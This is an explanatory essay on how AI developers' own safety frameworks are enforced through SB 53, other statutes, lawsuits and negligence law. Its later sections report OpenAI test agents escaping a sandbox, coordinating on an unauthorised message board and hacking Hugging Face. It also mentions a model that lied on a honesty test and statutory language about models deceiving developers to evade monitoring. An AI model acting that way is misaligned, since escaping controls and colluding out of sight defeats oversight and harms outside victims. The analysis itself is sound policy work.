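# Liability and enforcement of frontier AI developers' own safety frameworks

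## Safety frameworks and what makes a promise enforceable

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards it will put in place at each level of capability. The best-known frameworks come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models; several US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it. A commitment is enforceable when someone other than the company that made it can detect and penalize a breach.

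Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. According to its announcement of the framework's third version (Anthropic, 2026), language models were then essentially chat interfaces, and the company wanted a way to handle risks that did not yet exist but could appear quickly. It adopted conditional, or if-then, commitments, which require it to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within a few months. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a larger group of companies promised to publish their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve that had done so, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and six that had promised to but had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

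### From capability threshold to release

For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

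Anthropic then has to determine whether a given model has crossed the threshold. Its staff test the model, and the company publishes the results in a Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. The tests are not always conclusive. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company no longer claims to have a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. In doubtful cases, Anthropic has applied the safeguards as a precaution.

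Anthropic activated the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards for this threshold in May 2025. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions, subject to access controls. The company's own testers and outsiders working for a bounty keep trying to break through the classifiers. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

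Anthropic's specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an additional oversight body, afterwards. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for proceeding leans heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. A Risk Report must undergo outside review if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were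 safe.

Anthropic's staff and directors therefore set the thresholds, test the model against them and judge the results. They can also change the thresholds. The board has to approve any change and the company records it in a public changelog, but no outsider can veto it. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. It revised the threshold for automated research in April and July, and the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May.

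### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

The largest of these changes came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Anthropic now promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It moved more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

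In an appendix, Anthropic still pledges to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A similar duty applies if all the competitors at that capability level can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker.

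Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that the public case for action was weak because test results were ambiguous, that US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company could meet the highest safeguard levels alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, judged the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

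Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because the admission would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Their initial reaction to the new policy was still negative. They argue that breaking an explicit pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report that concedes a high risk but justifies deployment will draw much less. They also worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

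Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view, particularly because version 3.0 also introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals. They think both add transparency and help make up for the lost pledge. They also point out that Anthropic had lowered none of its existing safeguards, and that the old pledge had been weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to reduce its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. Ten months before the revision, Ayobami (2025) had cited that footnote in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* as a sign that safety decisions become strategic when competing companies make them alone. Williams and Freund prefer candour about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also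 implies that the company would probably have abandoned the earlier promise once keeping it became a burden.

Other developers have also loosened their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Between Anthropic's versions 2.2 and 3.0, Zhu counted 56 such changes, 4 that strengthened a commitment and 26 additions. On a strict reading, readers could not identify 58 of those 86 changes from Anthropic's published account. The exact figures warrant some caution because Anthropic's own Claude models did much of the coding and no person other than Zhu coded the texts independently. The overall direction was the same when other Claude models recoded a sample and when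 Zhu left out changes that had mixed effects.

### How far companies have kept voluntary commitments

A company may keep a promise even when it is free to abandon it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight older commitments, which the White House secured from AI companies from 2023 onwards. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording, and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of 16 companies had met them. Two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

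The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which a seller has every commercial reason to do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The results section of the paper puts this average at 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7% it cannot exceed about 21%.)

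A zero in this study means that the company did not publish sufficient evidence, not necessarily that it broke a promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a security team may have good reasons not to. The scores are therefore a better measure of what outsiders can verify than of what companies did. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verification to the design of the commitments, since nobody set up a mechanism to monitor them.

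There is even less evidence on whether developers follow their safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audit exists. Researchers have scored the text of the frameworks in detail. Stelling and colleagues marked all twelve against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, OpenAI's scored 33% and Cohere's 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and even a framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve would score 54%.

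A framework's wording matters more for enforcement than its total score. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify, and none included a promise to let external evaluators report without interference.

Individual developers have also lapsed. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the customary summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

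### Four conditions of enforceability

These cases suggest that a binding commitment would need a duty that its author cannot freely change, a way to detect breaches, someone entitled to act on them, and a sanction that outweighs the gain from a breach.

A duty that nobody could change would not suit a technology that moves this fast, and Williams and Freund count Anthropic's willingness to revise its policy in its favour. The difficulty is that Anthropic's own board approves the revisions. A statute can fix part of the duty from outside the company. California's SB 53, for example, makes developers liable to fines for breaching their own frameworks, though they may still amend a framework if they publish a justification.

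Detection depends on precise wording and on access. An auditor cannot establish that a company failed to do something it "may consider" doing. An auditor who sees only the current text also cannot notice that the last revision removed a commitment, so Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

Someone must also have the power to act on a breach. A framework is normally a statement to the public, not a contract with a particular person, so people generally cannot sue just because the company departed from it. Legislators can give a public official the power to enforce it, or give people injured by a breach the right to sue, which lawyers call a private right of action. A professional body can hold similar power over its own members.

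The condition that the sanction must outweigh the gain can be written as an inequality. Breach is deterred when

**G < d × c × S**

where G is the gain from the breach, d the chance that someone detects it, c the chance of a sanction once someone has detected it, and S the size of the sanction.

A hypothetical developer's framework calls for ten more weeks of safeguard testing before a release, and skipping the tests would earn the developer an extra $60 million. Outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the breach, half of discovered breaches lead to a penalty, and the penalty is $100 million. The expected cost of the breach is 0.3 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $15 million, so the breach is profitable. If legislators changed only the penalty, they would have to set it above $400 million to deter the breach. Alternatively, compulsory audits and a well-staffed regulator might raise the chance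 of detection to 90% and the chance of a penalty after detection to 80%. The same $100 million penalty would then have an expected cost of $72 million, which exceeds the $60 million gain. A fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation under SB 53, would not deter this developer even if detection and punishment were certain.

The calculation assumes that the company knows the odds and cares only about money. In practice, S also includes lost customers, departing staff and damage to reputation, and whatever force the old pause pledge had came from losses of this kind. S is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the harm from a catastrophe could be far larger than that. Competition raises G, because a developer gains more by not waiting when its rivals are close. A rule that binds all developers can therefore reduce G as well as raise the expected sanction, which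 is the sound part of Anthropic's argument about collective action.

None of this helps if the developer can change the duty at will. If the invented company deletes the ten weeks of testing from its framework the day before the release, skipping the tests is no longer a breach, so the chance of a sanction falls to zero and the size of the penalty no longer matters.

### Liability, immunity and discipline

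Several legal instruments can supply the missing sanction. *Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The court decides how much precaution was reasonable in the circumstances (the standard of care), and a developer's own framework may be evidence on that question. Under *strict liability*, the defendant is liable for the harm regardless of how much care it took. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, which makes a sanction more likely. Both usually require harm, so a developer that skips its tests but causes no harm pays no damages.

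*Immunity* is a rule that bars a claim that could otherwise succeed, and a *safe harbour* shields from liability anyone who meets stated conditions. Such protection can strengthen enforcement, even though it limits liability, if a developer has it only while it keeps its safety commitments, because losing the protection is then the sanction for breaking them.

*Professional discipline* means sanctions that a licensing or membership body imposes on an individual practitioner, from a reprimand to the loss of a licence. The practitioner may lose a career over a breach while receiving only a small part of what the company gains from it.

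## California's SB 53 and the complaint against OpenAI

California was the first US state to make frontier developers' own safety frameworks legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act lets each developer decide in its framework which capabilities to test for and which safeguards to adopt, and requires the developer to follow that framework.

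*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains why California trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be out of date.

### What the act requires

The main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, they must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The act sets no minimum standard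 for any topic, so a developer could probably satisfy the requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it seldom uses outside assessors.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Nobody has to approve the justification. The act also has no provision keeping the old text in force until the new one is published, so a developer could apparently drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the justification weeks later.

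A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The developer also sends the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries.

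Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with their frameworks, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

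The act also protects employees who report violations if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation they have reasonable cause to suspect, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Because departing from the framework is a violation, a tester who sees colleagues skip a promised test can report it before any harm occurs. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass the reports to officers and directors each quarter.

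An employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These rules do not cover disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups, and staff outside safety roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employees are still probably the most likely source of evidence about what happens inside a developer, because the act does not require an outside audit.

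A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, withholds a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### The allegation of February 2026

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

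OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. It described its own wording as "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

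OpenAI stated its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. It could easily have amended the framework before the release, as the act allows, which makes its defence awkward. The defence may still succeed if a judge also finds the text ambiguous. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

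The Midas Project and OpenAI were already opponents. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode, demanding their communications with lawmakers and others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin called this intimidation, while OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company was gathering evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk. This history is a reason to check the Midas Project's claims against the documents. As the subpoenas illustrate, a private monitor can incur legal costs, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand records or bring a case.

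### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its official framework under SB 53. The Midas Project's second allegation, made in September, is based on this document. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the watchdog's claim that OpenAI undertook to assess each new model and assign it one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

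OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told *Fortune* that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices align with particular legal requirements. It had published ratings under the Preparedness Framework for all these models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats the three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity.

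The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the watchdog a weaker case than the press account suggests. OpenAI writes that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable" and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. It does not expressly promise to publish each model's tier. The allegation is stronger if the framework is read together with the act, which requires a summary of the results of assessments under the framework. If OpenAI's assessment produced a tier, that is an obvious result to publish. If OpenAI never assigned one, it would have to argue that doing so was not appropriate or practicable.

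The case is also stronger for some risk categories than for others. OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to it exploratory, but SB 53 does not list manipulation as such among its catastrophic risks. For cyber and biological threats, the published ratings already provide much of the information a tier would. For example, a model belongs in the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI's Critical rating describes a similar ability. A court might therefore treat the missing tier for these threats as a defect of form.

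Loss of control is the most serious part of the allegation and is harder for OpenAI to explain. SB 53 lists a model's evasion of control as a catastrophic risk, and the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of it. OpenAI can answer that it rates self-improvement, which it counts as one source of the risk, and that it describes the other loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But deception and unauthorised action still have no published rating, in a year when OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test environment. The outcome would depend on how far a court accepts the "exploratory" label as an excuse for the missing ratings.

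### What a $1 million penalty deters

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a court counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty for the three releases would be $3 million, or about 40 minutes of revenue. Counting all four categories separately for each release would raise it to $12 million, or a little over two and a half hours of revenue.

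Gallagher objects that the cap does little to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But a company's size is not quite the right comparison, because the deterrence inequality, G < d × c × S, includes the gain from the breach and not the company's wealth. A rich company will still avoid a $1 million fine if compliance costs it $10,000.

Publishing a tier is cheap in itself, and a failure to publish would almost certainly be noticed because anyone can read a system card. A $1 million penalty could be enough to deter this kind of breach if the attorney general regularly enforced it. Suppose publication would cost $50,000 in staff time and one breach in ten led to the full penalty. The expected penalty for a breach would be $100,000, so the company would publish.

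The penalty is large enough to make companies publish documents but far too small to make them postpone an important model. OpenAI's revenue at the reported rate is about $110 million a day. Losing 1% of one day's revenue to a delay would cost it more than the maximum penalty for one violation, even if detection and punishment were certain.

### Binding a company to its own words

If a developer's only legal duty is to follow its own framework, a more precise framework gives it more ways to break the law. Gallagher describes an example from xAI, although it predates SB 53. In its final framework of August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but because the threshold was a number, outsiders could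 see that the model's score exceeded it.

Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, and Deep Think's score on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also conducted further safety evaluations. The Midas Project suspects that the update ran on a new model, which Google released a week later, but could not prove this. The framework's imprecise wording and the Midas Project's limited access made the alleged breach very difficult to establish.

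There is already some evidence that developers respond to this incentive. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the act took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary, and says its risk tiers have no binding safeguards attached.

OpenAI now has a similar arrangement. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes the tiers at some length but does not tie specific safeguards to any of them. OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate" mitigations and to hold back a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It no longer names the more developed Preparedness Framework, which was at issue in the February allegation, as its framework for SB 53. Zhu's count of weakened commitments included some that developers had moved to another document,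 and under SB 53 such a move has legal consequences.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could be liable for falsely claiming to have followed its voluntary Preparedness Framework. But it would not be liable under the act merely for departing from the framework and saying so.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because legislators cannot know the best technical standards for such a fast-changing technology. Gallagher largely accepts this but objects to letting the companies write the standards. She would have an independent body of experts write them under public supervision, as happens with US accounting rules. Ball's argument supports leaving technical details out of the statute, but it does not require the law to accept whatever level of detail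 a developer prefers. Legislators could require developers to specify a test, a result and a consequence for each threshold, while letting them choose all three.

### Why the July breach fell outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California did not consider this a reportable incident under SB 53. The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Three of its four grounds require actual harm:

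- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.

The breach injured nobody, and no one has reported damage near $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This ground fits the breach best, because a test of hacking ability is not obviously a test designed to elicit deception. But a developer could still have several reasons to conclude that it has nothing to report.

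SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, blames the act's narrowness. Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers, and signed SB 53 instead. Wiener now says this was a mistake.

The act may still have a bearing on the breach, because the duty to follow the framework also covers risks from internal use, including a model's circumvention of oversight. In its framework, OpenAI says it runs models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with outward connections restricted by default. The attorney general could argue that a sandbox from which hundreds of agents escaped did not meet this description. OpenAI could reply that it had installed the restrictions and that the agents defeated them. The framework sets no standard for how strong a sandbox must be, which again favours the company that wrote it.

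OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 in August 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models could not get around internal controls. Constantin describes OpenAI as a former opponent of the act, but Kwon had said in 2025 that the company never opposed it and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

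The proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow, covering conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data would seem to fall outside it. But because the definition uses the word "could", an incident would not have to cause deaths or a billion dollars in damage to qualify, and the July breach clearly would. The amendments would therefore improve detection but would not raise the $1 million cap.

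### The attorney general's response

Attorney General Rob Bonta was already preparing to enforce the new AI laws in the year SB 53 passed. He announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" that year, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). In September 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks.

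Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state's two claims are that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law and that its testing practices created a public nuisance. The state says that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing. Press accounts of the complaint mention neither the missing risk tiers nor a claim for the SB 53 penalty. SB 53 may still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes.

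OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out his company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI published after the breach and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

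The older laws offer the state remedies that the SB 53 penalty lacks. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Fines under these laws are smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The total could be much larger if the court counted each consumer whom OpenAI misled.

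Giving up profits makes the sanction grow with the gain, but it does not deter a breach on its own. A company that loses its gain only when someone catches it still profits on average. If the sanction consists of the gain plus an additional penalty P, deterrence requires

**P > G × (1 − dc) / dc**

where dc is the combined chance of detection and sanction. In the earlier example of a developer that skips ten weeks of testing, the gain was $60 million and the combined chance was 15%. The developer would have to give up the $60 million and pay a further $340 million before the breach stopped being worthwhile.

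The dispute over the subpoenas also shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify a company's claims. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) relays a passage of the complaint from the trade publication CyberScoop. In it, the state says OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's description is accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena powers could not quickly learn what happened in more than 80 incidents.

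### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which OpenAI takes in as revenue in about 40 minutes. The shorter deadline matters more than the higher penalty because it lets the state investigate sooner.

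Illinois's SB 315 addresses verification more directly by requiring annual outside audits from 2028, so the state will be able to rely less on employees, watchdogs and the developer's own reports. An auditor can inspect internal records to establish, for example, whether OpenAI assigned a model a tier that it did not publish. But Gallagher warns that audits achieve little if the framework's requirements are weak. She thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

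The European Union has larger penalties and a stronger regulator than California. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they meet their binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. With the same 15% chance of detection and sanction, the expected fine would be $180 million, more than the $60 million gain in the example.

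The Frontier Governance Framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary for the EU. If the Commission found that failing to assess loss of control breached the AI Act, OpenAI could therefore be fined far more in the EU than in California. However, the 3% is a maximum, and the Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026.

### Federal preemption

Congress could displace all three state laws through preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state rule, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule and then broke it would violate SB 53, so California's attorney general could still seek a penalty.

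The effect of a federal law would depend mainly on whether it barred states from imposing stricter requirements. In March 2026, the White House recommended preempting state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. Under such a law, developers' frameworks could become purely voluntary again. Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

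OpenAI proposed a different arrangement in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes it as a "reverse federalism" that would write the approach of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law. This would spare developers from complying with several slightly different laws, but state attorneys general would lose influence if only a federal agency could enforce the federal law.

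A floor sets a national minimum and allows states to go further. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, adopted this approach in November 2026, calling it "floor preemption". In principle, Illinois could keep its audits and New York its 72-hour deadline if the federal rules were weaker, while the federal minimum would override any weaker state rule. California could keep enforcing SB 53 wherever it was at least as strict as the federal law. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill. Its effect on the states would likewise depend on whether they could keep stricter duties and whether their attorneys general could still enforce them.

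## Negligence law and the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 penalises a developer for departing from its framework even if nobody is harmed. A negligence claim requires harm, but the victim can sue without an AI-specific statute. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) conclude that frontier developers already face considerable liability for negligence, although courts have decided hardly any cases about general-purpose models.

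A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that type of harm. A safety framework is mainly relevant to breach, because it is evidence of which precautions the developer considered reasonable.

### The July 2026 hack as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a hack lasting several days. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, coordinating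 on an unauthorised message board.

**Duty.** Everyone owes reasonable care to people whose safety or property their activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. A company that tests whether its models can break into computers can certainly foresee a danger to other people's computers, so duty is probably the easiest element for a claimant to establish, at least where the harm is property damage. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable.

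**Breach of duty.** OpenAI's chronology is useful evidence for a claimant. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI records that in May agents used a shared software server in unexpected ways to communicate, and that in early July they compromised the server, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same server. OpenAI could argue that it could not have repaired a flaw it did not know about. A claimant could answer that a careful company would have stopped the tests or disconnected the server after the outage, and that neither step required knowing about the next flaw.

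Some security researchers blame the hack on a misconfigured test environment, as Jacobs (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. This explanation makes the hack sound less novel, but it would help a claimant, because courts are used to judging whether a company set up its equipment carefully.

**Causation.** OpenAI accepts that its models carried out the hack, but the claimant must also show that the hack would not have happened without OpenAI's carelessness. This is simple if the carelessness was continuing the tests after the outage, because ending the tests would have stopped the agents. It would be much harder to show that a better risk assessment in the spring would have led OpenAI to build a stronger sandbox, and that the agents would not have escaped from it.

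**Damage.** Hugging Face had to investigate more than 17,000 actions by the agents and contain the intrusion. Nobody has reported an injury or destroyed equipment, and US courts generally do not award negligence damages for financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from the area.

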